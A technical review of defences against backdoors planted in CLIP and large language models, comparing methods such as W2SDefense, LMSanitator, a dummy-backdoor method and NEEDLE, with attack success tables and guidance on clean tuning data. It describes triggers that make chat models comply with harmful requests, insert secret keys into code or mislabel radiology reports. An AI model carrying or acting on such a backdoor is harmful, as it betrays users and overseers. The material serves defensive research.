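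The teacher processes the same clean text as the student, so, like ordinary tuning, it provides no signal about how to respond to a trigger. Tests of the separate loss terms suggest that the defence works by reorganising the student's features. On SST-2 with the trigger sentence, training LLaMA3-8B with the classification loss alone left the attack success rate at 99.89%. Adding the teacher's probabilities reduced it to 84.27%, whereas adding the teacher's features reduced it to 5.39%. For Vicuna-7B, the rates were 91.20% with probabilities and 5.83% with features.

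W2SDefense resembles RVPT on images, but it pulls features towards those of an unrelated model, whereas RVPT pushes them away from those of the infected encoder. In both cases, small adjustments to the old features are no longer enough to reach a low loss.

For the "mn" trigger on SST-2, W2SDefense reduced the attack success rate from 99.78% to 2.20% on LLaMA3-8B, from 99.78% to 6.27% on Vicuna-7B and from 92.85% to 7.04% on Qwen2.5-7B. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of plain LoRA's. Structural triggers were again the hardest to defend against. On AG News, they still worked 37.60% of the time on LLaMA3-8B and 46.80% on Vicuna-7B. The method also worked with trained prompts, though less consistently. On LLaMA3-8B, the remaining attack success rate was 0.11% with P-tuning and 20.35% with prompt tuning.

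The LoRA in these tests was large, with a rank of 512. At that rank, the two matrices added for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix have a quarter as many entries as the matrix itself. Plain LoRA still failed, and the paper found that raising the rank did not by itself remove the backdoor. That result counts against the paper's own explanation that LoRA forgets too little because it trains too few parameters.

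The main drawback is the need for a trusted teacher. If the teacher also has a backdoor, matching its features could preserve that backdoor or introduce a new one. The defender must also tune the whole teacher and run it on every training sample, though only the student is needed afterwards.

A defender with a clean BERT could also use it for the task directly. Zhao and colleagues measured 92.99% accuracy on SST-2 for a clean, fully tuned BERT-large, and W2SDefense reaches 95.83% with LLaMA3-8B, so repairing the large model gains the user roughly 3 points. Repair is easier to justify on tasks that a small model can't do, but the small model may then be a poor teacher.

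### Using poor forgetting to detect triggers

PSIM is the filter, mentioned earlier, that Zhao and colleagues train on clean text with random labels. It relies on the weakness that the other defences try to fix. If two labels are equally common and unrelated to the text, the expected loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to one of them. The loss is smallest at p = 0.5, so the model learns to be unsure about clean text, while the trigger still makes it confident. PSIM rejects any text on which confidence exceeds 0.7 and passes the rest to the user's ordinary tuned model.

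For LoRA-tuned RoBERTa and LLaMA on SST-2, PSIM reduced the attack success rate to zero with the trigger "mn" and to at most 0.14% with the trigger sentence. It was less effective against structural triggers, leaving a success rate of 33.03% on BERT and 29.04% on LLaMA. PSIM also rejects some clean text, which reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.49% to 86.34% in the trigger-sentence setting.

If the signal comes from poor forgetting, a detector that trains more parameters should work less well. One comparison fits this prediction. For BERT with "mn", the attack success rate was 7.92% when Zhao and colleagues trained the detector with P-tuning v1 and 27.79% with P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters. But a fully tuned detector had the lowest rate, 3.63%. Training on random labels may not be enough to overwrite the trigger, even with full tuning.

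PSIM is unreliable against task-agnostic attacks. With LoRA on SST-2, Kim and colleagues found that attack success rates under PSIM were still 56.22% for POR and 99.77% for NeuBA, even after they adjusted the confidence threshold. Because these attacks target a vector rather than a label, the new classifier may assign that vector to a label with only ordinary confidence.

*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) looks instead for the abnormal output vectors that triggers produce. It inserts trainable word embeddings into clean sentences and adjusts them until the model's output is abnormal. This is easier than searching for the trigger because embeddings, unlike words, can change gradually. In use, LMSanitator compares the model's output on each new text with the vectors it has found. A close match means the text contains a trigger, which LMSanitator removes before classifying the text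 again.

Freezing the base helps because the attacker's vector stays where the defender found it, whereas full tuning could move it. LMSanitator found 239 of 252 planted backdoors and correctly judged whether a model was infected in 92.8% of 960 cases. It usually reduced the attack success rate to below 1%. Wei and colleagues also tested two infected models published on Hugging Face by other researchers and found 11 of their 12 backdoors. The method needs only clean sentences, but it is limited to prompt tuning and to attacks that produce a recognisable output vector.

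Filters that use only the text miss triggers that read naturally. ONION deletes words that lower a sentence's probability under GPT-2. On a LoRA-tuned BERT, Zhao and colleagues found that ONION reduced the attack success rate of the trigger word "mn" to 20.68% but left that of the trigger sentence at 93.50%.

### Larger models and harmful text

The largest models in the Obliviate tests were BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, with about 340 and 355 million parameters. Obliviate left POR at 2% to 4% on them, slightly better than on the base versions. The RoRA tests reached 7 billion parameters, but only on two-label classification. W2SDefense covers the widest range of sizes, and size made no clear difference there to the defence or to plain LoRA. With "mn" on SST-2, the defence left 4.51% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6.38% on the 3B version and 3.41% on the 14B version, while plain LoRA left at least 94% in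 each case. The paper's 7B figures in this comparison repeat those for LLaMA3-8B, which is probably a copying error.

W2SDefense also worked on a summarisation task. The attacker had trained Qwen2.5 to summarise radiology reports as "no special concern needed" whenever the trigger appeared. Plain LoRA left the attack success rate at 95.62%, while W2SDefense reduced it to 0.19%. BERT can't write summaries, so the teacher was a smaller version of the student. A defender would therefore need a trustworthy small model with the same architecture as the suspect one.

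In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous kind of backdoor, whose trigger makes a chat model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and counted an attack as successful when the model did not refuse. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama as a percentage of 99 harmful requests.

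| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 | 92.93 | 77.78 |
| Tuning on refusals | 57.58 | 87.88 | 24.24 |
| CROW | 75.76 | 90.91 | 76.77 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 | 58.59 | 16.16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01 | 7.07 | 2.02 |

The simple baseline, tuning on refusals, trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain no trigger. CROW penalises abrupt changes in the model's features from one layer to the next. BEEAR searches for feature changes that cause bad answers and trains the model to answer safely despite them. BEEAR reached 8.08%, but it also reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

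The dummy-backdoor method first plants a second backdoor with a trigger the defender knows, "BadMagic", then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain it. Each stage uses LoRA and 200 examples with the known trigger. This also largely removes the unknown backdoor. On Qwen and Mistral, the attack success rate fell to 3.03% or less for all three triggers, though Mistral's helpfulness dropped by about half a point.

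Like the perturbed images in CBPT, the dummy stands in for the real trigger, and it helps only if the two affect the model in similar ways. To measure this similarity, Iwahana and colleagues averaged the change each trigger caused in the model's features and compared the directions of the changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. Some of this similarity may arise because both triggers lead to similar answers.

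The random string "BadMagic" was probably an easy case. The infected Llama already complied with a third of the harmful requests containing it before the defender had planted anything, so the attacker's backdoor had partly generalised to odd strings. With the style and structure triggers, the model initially complied with under 10% of the requests, and the defence still worked.

The defender has to know what the attacker wants. A dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The attacks may also have been easier to overcome than those in the classification tests, because Iwahana and colleagues planted them with LoRA. Luong and Chen argue that LoRA updates are weak, and if so, a backdoor planted with LoRA may be weak too. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the success rate of backdoors planted by full tuning fell to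 between 2% and 6%, but the defender also retrained all the weights.

### When the defender knows the trigger

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared defences on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code. After tuning on clean examples, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 69.25% on Gemma and 65.42% on Qwen, with wide variation between attacks. CROW, which had failed on Llama, reduced ASR to 5.00% on Gemma but lowered the model's performance on standard tests by 14.80%. On Qwen, ASR was still 63.25% after CROW.

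One baseline inserted the real trigger into general instructions and trained the model to answer them normally. This cut the attack success rate to 1% or less for insults and false refusals, but left it at 84% to 91.5% for the code attack, probably because the code backdoor needs a request for code as well as the trigger, and the training instructions were mostly about other things. Training on samples that contain the trigger may therefore fail to remove a backdoor if the samples come from a different task.

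NEEDLE, the paper's own method, needs the trigger but no training. It compares the model's average features on triggered and ordinary prompts to find a backdoor direction b in each layer. It then edits the weight matrices so that the layer no longer adds anything along b. The mean attack success rate fell to 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen.

The method changes the base, so it isn't a frozen-model defence, but its main edit bears on the argument about LoRA's rank. The new matrix is

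W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²,

where u is b without the parts that overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The subtracted term has rank one, so a rank-one LoRA could store it and leave W frozen. On Gemma, this edit alone, applied across layers 12 to 34, reduced one of the insult attacks to 2%. Low rank is therefore no obstacle once the defender knows the direction. Clean samples don't reveal it.

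Defenders of generative models, unlike defenders of classifiers, also need to check whether a defense makes the model answer more harmful requests. When Kim, Lampos and Drayson removed b without protecting the refusal directions, the ASR of the same insult attack fell to 5.50%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 points. CROW raised that share by an average of 19.78 points on Gemma. A defender who measured only ASR and performance on ordinary tasks would have missed both increases.

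## Choosing the clean samples

Most defenders don't know the trigger, so their clean samples don't contain it. Each defence uses these samples differently. RVPT uses them to determine which features survive the repelling penalty. CBPT adds stand-in triggers to them and also uses them as the real images that the stand-ins move towards. Obliviate and RoRA use them to set the direction of an update, which the defence then strengthens.

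### How many samples

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of images per class in RVPT. The table shows the resulting total number of images for ImageNet and for the 37 pet breeds, and the effect on attack success rate (ASR).

| Images per class | ImageNet total | Pets total | Effect of RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 37 | BadNet and Blended close to 0, BadCLIP much lower |
| 8 | 8,000 | 296 | BadCLIP below 5% |
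| 16 | 16,000 | 592 | BadCLIP at 2.76% |
| 32 | 32,000 | 1,184 | No further improvement |

CleanCLIP uses 250,000 image-caption pairs, about 16 times the 16,000 labeled images RVPT usually uses on ImageNet. The difference in effort is smaller, because web images come with captions, whereas someone has to label RVPT's images.

These results may understate how useful a few images can be, because more images per class also mean more training updates when the number of epochs is fixed. At 50 epochs and 32 images per batch, one image per class gives about 1,600 updates and 16 give 25,000. A defender with few images could train for longer, but nobody has shown whether that would match the results from using more images.

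On the pet breeds, just over two minutes of training on 592 images reduced BadNet to 0.30%, Blended to 0.64% and WaNet to 1.59%. Zhang and colleagues tested BadCLIP only on ImageNet, so eight images per class may not be enough against it on a task with 37 classes.

CBPT seems to need even fewer clean images. Kong and colleagues normally use 16 per class, but they report effective protection against BadCLIP with one. They attribute this to the small number of trained parameters, but that explanation is doubtful because CBPT trains 2,048 parameters for each ImageNet class, which is a lot to fit to one image. The stand-in triggers are a more likely reason, because training can move the captions away from them.

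CBPT normally moves each stand-in towards the farthest image of the guessed class, but with only one image per class, it can't choose which image to use. In a test with the usual 16 images per class, picking the image at random left BadCLIP at 7.61%, compared with 0.54% for picking the farthest. A defender with one image per class would probably get a result closer to the random one.

Small samples also worked in older defences that change the model itself. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) describes a method that tunes masks over a network's neurons and reports reasonable results with ten images, one from each class of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10.

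The language-model defences have used far more data. Kim and colleagues trained Obliviate on 6,000 samples for each classification task, or about 3,000 per label for two-label film reviews. They used another 872 to 2,000 samples to choose the strength of the two added losses. Luong and Chen tuned RoRA on the clean training sets of their three tasks. Neither paper's ablations vary the number of samples, so there is no evidence that either defence would work with 16 per label.

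Obliviate may not work with 32 reviews instead of 6,000, because only the training samples limit the growth of its added weights. With so few, the weights could grow unchecked in many more harmful directions. The 2-point limit for choosing the strength would also be less reliable with fewer reviews to test on. Two points is about 17 reviews out of 872 but only two out of 100, so chance could decide which setting passes.

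### Where the samples come from

A defender with few labelled images might use a large public dataset instead. The full retraining on CC3M pairs described earlier left BadCLIP's ASR at 92.50%. When Zhang and colleagues added RVPT's penalty, ASR fell to 18.23%, with clean accuracy at 54.66%. Tuning prompts with the same penalty on 16 ImageNet images per class gave a lower ASR, 2.76%, and higher clean accuracy, 61.81%.

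They again blame mismatched features. In their explanation, training on CC3M would preserve features unnecessary for the ImageNet task, including some that the trigger uses, and might lose others that distinguish ImageNet classes.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The CC3M run used CLIP's contrastive loss on captions and retrained both encoders, while the prompt run used a classification loss on labels and froze both. A cleaner test is possible because Zhang and colleagues already used a captioned version of ImageNet to test image search. Retraining CLIP on those captions, with the same contrastive loss and number of pairs as in the CC3M run, would change only the source of the data.

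CC3M might also fail for nearly the opposite reason, because it resembles the attacker's data too closely. The attack in these experiments used pairs from CC3M to plant its backdoor. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that clean images from an infected model's own training set preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor working, notably with plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack. The paper suggests that unfamiliar images help by moving the weights further from their values after the attack.

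Wei and colleagues compared several sources of clean images for repairing small image classifiers. Each clean set was 5% as large as the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The table shows the results, in per cent, of plain fine-tuning on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNet backdoor.

| Source of the clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the original dataset | 88.72 | 1.90 |
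| The same kind of images with altered brightness | 88.23 | 1.57 |
| Produced by an image generator | 86.19 | 3.23 |
| Selected from ImageNet and shrunk | 76.42 | 1.67 |

All four sources removed the backdoor, but accuracy was 12 points lower with the ImageNet pictures than with the held-out images. ANP and NPD, two repair methods that make smaller changes to the model, lost only about 6 and 4 points when the ImageNet pictures replaced the held-out images. Frozen-base tuning might also lose less accuracy because it leaves the original weights unchanged. It is less clear that RVPT would, since its penalty is designed to cause large changes in the features.

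The CC3M result for CLIP partly fits both explanations. Accuracy fell, as expected if the data didn't match ImageNet, and the backdoor survived, as it might if the data were too familiar. BadCLIP is also much harder to remove than BadNet, so the results of the two sets of experiments may differ mainly because of the attack.

Wei and colleagues also propose making foreign images more useful for the repair by slightly adjusting each image's pixels until the infected model is more confident of the correct label. This raised accuracy with the ImageNet pictures from 76.42% to 85.06%. However, the adjustment could add something like the trigger to images of the target class, since that would also raise the model's confidence. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the adjustment and report that the results don't look like poisoned images. Applying the idea to CLIP would require checking again for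 this resemblance, because BadCLIP's trigger is optimised to resemble the target class.

### When the target class is missing

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's target class can't make sure the samples include it. The target might be a rare class with no labelled images, or one the user adds after tuning. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by removing the target class from RVPT's tuning images and keeping it in the test.

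On ImageNet, BadCLIP's attack success rate rose only from 2.76% to 3.39%, and clean accuracy was unchanged at about 61.9%. The success rates of BadNet, Blended and WaNet stayed at or below 0.33% on ImageNet, Caltech101 and the pet breeds. The main drawback was a drop of about 2 points in clean accuracy on the pet breeds.

Blended and WaNet did slightly worse on the pets when the target class was missing from the tuning data, with ASR falling to zero. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that RVPT has filtered out the trigger's pattern, but the tuned model may just have become less likely to predict a class that was absent from tuning. Such a model would have a low ASR whether or not the trigger still affected it. If the 37 breeds are equally common in the test, misclassifying every image of the target breed, the samoyed, would lower accuracy by 2.7 points, so a loss of 2 points could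 mean that the model now misses most of them. On ImageNet, losing the whole banana class would lower accuracy by only 0.1 points, too little to notice in the overall score. Accuracy on clean images of the target class would show which explanation is right.

CBPT depends more heavily on having samples from every class. It needs at least one image labelled "banana" to build a stand-in aimed at bananas, so if the attacker's target class has no image, CBPT can't build the stand-ins most relevant to the attack. Kong and colleagues' main experiments draw images from all the classes. Coverage also mattered in the related task of finding poisoned items in training data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares items with a few verified examples, and its results depended more on how those examples were spread across classes than on their number.

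### Contaminated, mislabelled and unlabelled samples

The attacker cannot tamper with images that a hospital or factory collects for itself. But if the defender takes samples from public sources, the same attacker may have poisoned them.

None of the main experiments on RVPT, CBPT, Obliviate or RoRA uses a contaminated tuning set, and Zhang and colleagues list the dependence on clean data as a limitation. The closest evidence comes from older defences that change the whole model. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested two of these defences in *META-SIFT*, using an infected traffic-sign classifier and 1,000 supposedly clean images. ASR was 97.4% without a defence.

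| Defence | All 1,000 clean | Some poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 12.58 | 81.82 (8 images) |
| Neural Cleanse | 18.83 | 62.67 (30 images) |

Both defences put simulated triggers on some of the samples and train the model to ignore them. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more fragile because it puts triggers on fewer samples, so a handful of poisoned samples can outweigh them. CBPT also relies on simulated triggers, which is a reason to test it in the same way.

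For RVPT, the harm from a triggered sample would depend on its label. A triggered photograph of a dog labelled "banana" trains the prompts to keep the trigger's features, which the penalty would otherwise push away. The same photograph labelled "dog" would help, because it provides the signal that clean samples lack.

Sampling equally from every class makes the first case more likely. In the standard CLIP attack, only 1,500 of the 500,000 pairs (0.3%) are poisoned, but all of them have banana captions. If the data also includes 500 real pictures of bananas, three-quarters of the images with banana captions carry the trigger, and a defender who draws 16 of these images at random will get about 12 poisoned ones.

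Inspecting the samples would catch many of these, since a dog labelled "banana" is easy to spot. Inspection is much less reliable when the attacker adds a faint trigger to images of real bananas and leaves the label correct. According to Han and colleagues, the 48 professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. Han and colleagues also argue that a confirmed poisoned example is worth keeping because it carries information that clean examples don't. For someone repairing a model, that information may include the actual trigger.

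Labelling mistakes that don't involve a trigger should mostly lower accuracy. CBPT may be more sensitive to them because it selects the farthest image of the guessed class. If someone has labelled a truck as a lemon, the truck is probably the "lemon" farthest from any banana, so CBPT will aim its stand-ins at that image. This follows from the procedure, but nobody has measured how much it matters.

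Methods that repair whole models have worked with unlabelled images. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the infected model's outputs, and resets some of the new model's layers to keep it from inheriting the backdoor. The method worked against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign images, even when the unlabelled images came from outside the original dataset.

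Something similar might work with a frozen base, but this is untested. RVPT's penalty needs no labels, and the infected CLIP could supply labels for the classification loss, since it classifies clean images normally. However, its mistakes would then enter the training data. Worse, it would give any triggered image among the samples the harmful target label.

### A checklist for the defender

- Collect the samples from the task itself, preferably from a source that the model's publisher could not have altered.
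- For RVPT, start with 16 images per class. Eight may do if labels are expensive, but one is too few against BadCLIP.
- Include every class. For CBPT this is essential, and for RVPT it protects accuracy.
- Inspect the samples one class at a time, because poisoned ones are likely to share a label.
- Set aside enough labelled samples to detect a 2-point loss of accuracy, and check accuracy for each class as well as overall.
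- Keep any sample that turns out to contain a trigger. Correct its label if necessary, and use copies of the trigger on other images to test the repaired model.

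## Testing on datasets the defence was not tuned on

Samples from the task itself make the best tuning data, but people often reuse a repaired model for other tasks. A team that tuned prompts on general photographs might later use the same encoder to classify photos of pets, recognise drawings or write captions. Testers have to measure the protection on data not used for tuning to find out whether it carries over.

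### The test procedure

Call the tuning dataset A and the new dataset B.

1. Fix a backdoored encoder whose target class belongs to B, and measure attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) on B without a defence.
2. Tune the added parameters on clean samples from A.
3. Freeze the added parameters. After this, nothing from B may influence them, including the choice of settings.
4. Measure clean accuracy on B's test images, using captions for B's classes.
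5. Add the trigger to the test images from outside the target class and measure ASR.

The backdoor's target class must be one of the classes in dataset B, because otherwise the attack success rate (ASR) is meaningless. If the target class is "banana" and B contains only pets, the model cannot classify any photograph as a banana. ASR is then zero whatever the defence does, even though the trigger could still make the model mistake a beagle for another breed.

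The test dataset may contain classes that were not in the dataset used to tune the defence, and the defence may have discarded features needed to recognise them. It may instead contain the same classes in another visual style, such as sketches. The user may also give the encoder a new task, such as encoding images for a captioning model, which uses the encoder's output differently.

### New classes: objects and pets

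RVPT uses visual prompts to repel features from the frozen encoder. Zhang and colleagues tuned it on ImageNet, then tested it on Caltech101, with "accordion" as the target, and on the 37 breeds of OxfordPets, with "samoyed" as the target. The table gives ASR in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Test | No defence | CleanCLIP | RVPT tuned on ImageNet | RVPT tuned on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
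| Caltech101, BadNet | 91.38 (93.06) | 36.87 (91.18) | 2.32 (89.33) | 0.00 (94.02) |
| Caltech101, Blended | 92.69 (93.41) | 1.14 (90.77) | 0.61 (89.91) | 0.00 (94.34) |
| Caltech101, WaNet | 63.21 (92.86) | 9.35 (91.54) | 1.80 (89.66) | 0.08 (93.89) |
| OxfordPets, BadNet | 86.83 (82.91) | 25.72 (82.49) | 2.86 (82.65) | 0.30 (88.60) |
| OxfordPets, Blended | 99.80 (85.10) | 4.17 (83.41) | 0.53 (83.49) | 0.64 (88.87) |
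| OxfordPets, WaNet | 87.97 (83.93) | 12.61 (81.10) | 2.49 (82.66) | 1.59 (88.53) |

Most of the protection carries over to these datasets. In all six tests, ASR stays below 3% and is lower than with CleanCLIP. This comparison is fairer to CleanCLIP than the one on ImageNet, because neither defence was trained on the test dataset.

The trigger still has some effect. With RVPT tuned on ImageNet, the model mislabels about 17% of clean pet photographs. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the 36 wrong breeds, the model would label about 0.5% of photographs as samoyeds. Blended's rate is about the same, at 0.53%, but BadNet's is higher, at 2.86%. Real mistakes are not spread evenly, because a samoyed looks more like other fluffy white dogs than like a beagle, so only a clean encoder could give the true background rate.

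The loss of accuracy is clearer on Caltech101. In the BadNet test, the error rate is 10.7% with RVPT tuned on ImageNet, compared with 6.9% for the undefended model and 6.0% with RVPT tuned on Caltech101. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some features that aren't needed to classify ImageNet images distinguish Caltech101's classes. If so, the higher error rate would be a direct consequence of the repelling penalty. They also mention that visual prompts tend to overfit the dataset they are tuned on.

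In the BadNet test on pet photographs, RVPT tuned on ImageNet is 0.26 points less accurate than the backdoored model and 3.77 points less accurate than the original CLIP, which scored 86.42% before the attacker altered it. Most of the 3.77-point gap comes from the attacker's extra training. Tuning RVPT on pet photographs instead more than makes up for that loss.

### How new were the new classes?

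Both datasets are similar in content to ImageNet, which contains many everyday objects and more than a hundred dog breeds. The two target classes, accordion and samoyed, are also ImageNet classes, so the tuning set included 16 labelled images of each. The test therefore shows transfer to a new dataset, but not to a target the defender has never seen. RVPT also worked when the target class was missing from the tuning images, but in that experiment the tuning and test images came from the same dataset. A harder test would use a new dataset and also leave the target class out of the tuning images.

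Results from *CLIP-Inspector* suggest that these two datasets are also among the easier ones for tuned prompts. The paper trained text prompts for clean CLIP models on some of the classes in each of ten datasets, then compared accuracy on those classes with accuracy on the rest.

| Dataset | Classes used in tuning | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 95.68% | 96.66% | +0.98 |
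| Caltech101 | 98.19% | 93.12% | −5.07 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 94.30% | 73.62% | −20.68 |
| DTD (textures) | 75.60% | 50.46% | −25.14 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 91.14% | 47.54% | −43.60 |

These numbers show that a method can appear to generalise well on pets and everyday objects yet lose nearly half its accuracy on satellite images. An industrial or medical user's images are more likely to resemble those in the bottom rows. The numbers don't predict how RVPT would do, because the prompts were on the text side and some of the untuned classes may simply be harder.

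The test is also easier because it includes only BadNet, Blended and WaNet, and not BadCLIP, the hardest attack to stop on ImageNet.

### The same classes in other styles

BadCLIP does appear in the tests on variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains artworks, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers often get them wrong. The table shows results for an encoder infected with BadCLIP. RVPT was tuned on ordinary ImageNet, and CleanCLIP on web captions.

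| Test images | CA, no defence | CA, CleanCLIP | CA, RVPT | ASR, CleanCLIP | ASR, RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.33 | 57.55 | 61.81 | 89.70 | 2.76 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 53.49 | 50.60 | 52.53 | 92.04 | 3.43 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.19 | 34.44 | 34.06 | 85.62 | 1.67 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.49 | 60.93 | 57.37 | 89.03 | 6.75 |
| ImageNet-A | 30.80 | 25.52 | 16.84 | 98.18 | 12.84 |

RVPT stops far more attacks than CleanCLIP on every ImageNet variant, but it loses its advantage in clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about 4 points higher than CleanCLIP's on ImageNet, level with it on sketches, and almost 9 points lower on ImageNet-A.

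Results are worst on ImageNet-A by both measures. About one triggered image in eight still gets the attacker's label, and clean accuracy falls by nearly half. With the BadNet encoder, clean accuracy also falls by nearly half, from 31.47% to 16.52%. The ASR for that encoder is only 1.64%, but the model gets about five in six clean images wrong.

Zhang and colleagues see the loss as a sign that RVPT works as intended, because it makes the encoder concentrate on features that predict ImageNet's classes. This is plausible. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ordinary ImageNet classifiers get wrong, and CLIP does better on them partly because it has learned other features from its much broader training data. A defence that discards those features makes CLIP more like an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so a user who chose CLIP because it copes with unusual images would lose some of that benefit.

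Accuracy and protection don't always fall together. On sketches, clean accuracy falls by 6 points, but BadCLIP succeeds less often than on ImageNet. A defender therefore can't use clean accuracy on a new dataset to judge how much protection is left.

On ImageNet, RVPT's poisoned accuracy against BadCLIP is 53.90%, close to the 55.34% of a clean CLIP. The tests on new classes and new styles do not include poisoned accuracy, so some of the images counted as successes for the defence may have wrong labels other than the attacker's target.

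### Captions and image search

Zhang and colleagues also tested RVPT on the two tasks where plain prompts had partly worked, captioning with LLaVA-1.5 and image search. The captioning photographs came from MSCOCO, a standard captioning dataset. For image search, ASR is again the share of target-class captions for which the triggered image ranked in the top ten.

| Defence | Captioning ASR | BLEU | Search ASR | Search accuracy |
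|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.12 | 6.22 | 74.67 | 73.24 |
| CleanCLIP | 23.03 | 4.32 | 13.33 | 68.95 |
| Plain prompts | 81.21 | 4.64 | 22.67 | 71.88 |
| RVPT | 0 | 4.51 | 0 | 69.89 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions. RVPT stopped the attack completely on this test but lowered BLEU by more than a quarter, from 6.22 to 4.51. A clean CLIP model scored 7.65. Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as preserved, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

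The repelling penalty probably isn't the main cause, since plain prompts lowered BLEU almost as much. LLaVA was trained on features from an unmodified CLIP, and any prompts that change those features may make them less usable. LLaVA also uses the image patch vectors, whereas RVPT's losses apply to the class token. The patch vectors change only as a side effect, and nothing in the tuning keeps them useful for captions. Retraining the layers that connect CLIP to LLaVA, with the prompts in place, might recover some of the quality.

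The zero ASR for image search calls for some caution because the test may have been small. All the search ASRs in the table are whole multiples of 1/75, so there may have been as few as 75 captions. Even if each caption were an independent trial, zero successes in 75 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The evidence is weaker than that because the captions all shared one triggered image. After RVPT, that image ranked on average 82% of the way down the list, compared with 96% in a clean model, so the trigger still raised its ranking slightly.

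### CBPT's captions on new styles and new classes

CBPT, which tunes a separate caption for each class, was tested less broadly for transfer. It was tuned on ImageNet and tested on the same four variants. On ImageNet-V2, ASR rose by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 3.31 for full tuning and 2.55 for CleanCLIP. Kong and colleagues conclude that a change of style has little effect on the defence.

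ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the four changes. RVPT's ASR against BadCLIP rose by only 0.67 points there, but by 10 points on ImageNet-A. Kong and colleagues' comparison also plots only ASR, so it would not reveal a loss of accuracy like RVPT's on ImageNet-A, where ASR stayed fairly low.

There is still some reason to expect CBPT's protection to carry over to a different image style. If tuning has moved the banana caption away from the cluster of triggered images, a triggered sketch should be about as far from the caption as a triggered photograph. Clean accuracy is less certain to carry over, because the defender fitted each caption to a few photographs of the class and no drawings.

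New classes are a different matter, because each class has its own trained vectors. Suppose a defender tunes CBPT on ImageNet and then wants to sort pets. "Samoyed" has its own vectors because ImageNet includes that breed, but "Birman", a breed of cat, does not. The defender has three options:

- A plain caption such as "a photo of a Birman" works for ordinary images but has no protection.
- The vectors for "Siamese cat" would fit into the Birman caption. But training chose them for their effect in combination with another name, and they may not move the new caption away from triggered images.
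- The defender can tune new vectors on labelled photographs of Birmans. This is a sensible repair, but it is no longer a test of transfer.

The outcome can therefore depend on which target class the tester chooses. For example, CBPT might pass a test on pets when the target is the samoyed but fail when it is the Birman.

### When ordinary ASR misleads

Many datasets outside the standard benchmarks have only a few classes, so counting images that already belong to the target class can badly inflate ASR. Leaving those images out, as *GARD* also does, removes most of the inflation. The resulting ASR still counts images from other classes that the model mislabels as the target even without the trigger.

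Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, use a stricter measure called Flip-ASR. For a model f, a target class t, and an image xᵢ with true label yᵢ and triggered copy xᵢ′,

Flip-ASR = #{i : yᵢ ≠ t, f(xᵢ) ≠ t, f(xᵢ′) = t} / #{i : yᵢ ≠ t}.

An attack on an image counts as successful only if the image is not from the target class and the model assigns it the target label with the trigger but not without it.

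In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 tissue images, 600 healthy and 400 with a tumour. The attacker's target label is "no tumour". Without the trigger, the model gives that label to 570 of the healthy images and 40 of the tumour images. The table compares a trigger that has no effect with one that makes the model label another 300 tumour images "no tumour".

| Measure | Trigger has no effect | Trigger flips 300 tumours |
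|---|---|---|
| ASR over all images | 610/1,000 = 61% | 910/1,000 = 91% |
| ASR without the target class | 40/400 = 10% | 340/400 = 85% |
| Flip-ASR | 0/400 = 0% | 300/400 = 75% |

A harmless trigger has an attack success rate (ASR) of 61% when measured over all images. If a defender removed the backdoor completely, ASR would fall only from 91% to 61%, and the defender might conclude that the defence had mostly failed.

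Real experiments show the same effect. Jin and colleagues tested Latent, an older attack, on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, again with "no tumour" as the target. On images from a hospital that the model had not trained on, ordinary ASR was 57.02% and Flip-ASR was 1.89%. In another test, a model trained on handwritten digits had an ordinary ASR of 10.37% and a Flip-ASR of 0.04%. The target was the digit 2, and even without a trigger the model labelled 10.32% of the images as 2, because about a tenth of them were twos.

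RVPT's results on OxfordPets don't count correctly recognised samoyeds as successful attacks. If they did, ASR would be at least about 2.7%, but several of the results are below 1%. The results may still include ordinary mistakes, which Flip-ASR would remove.

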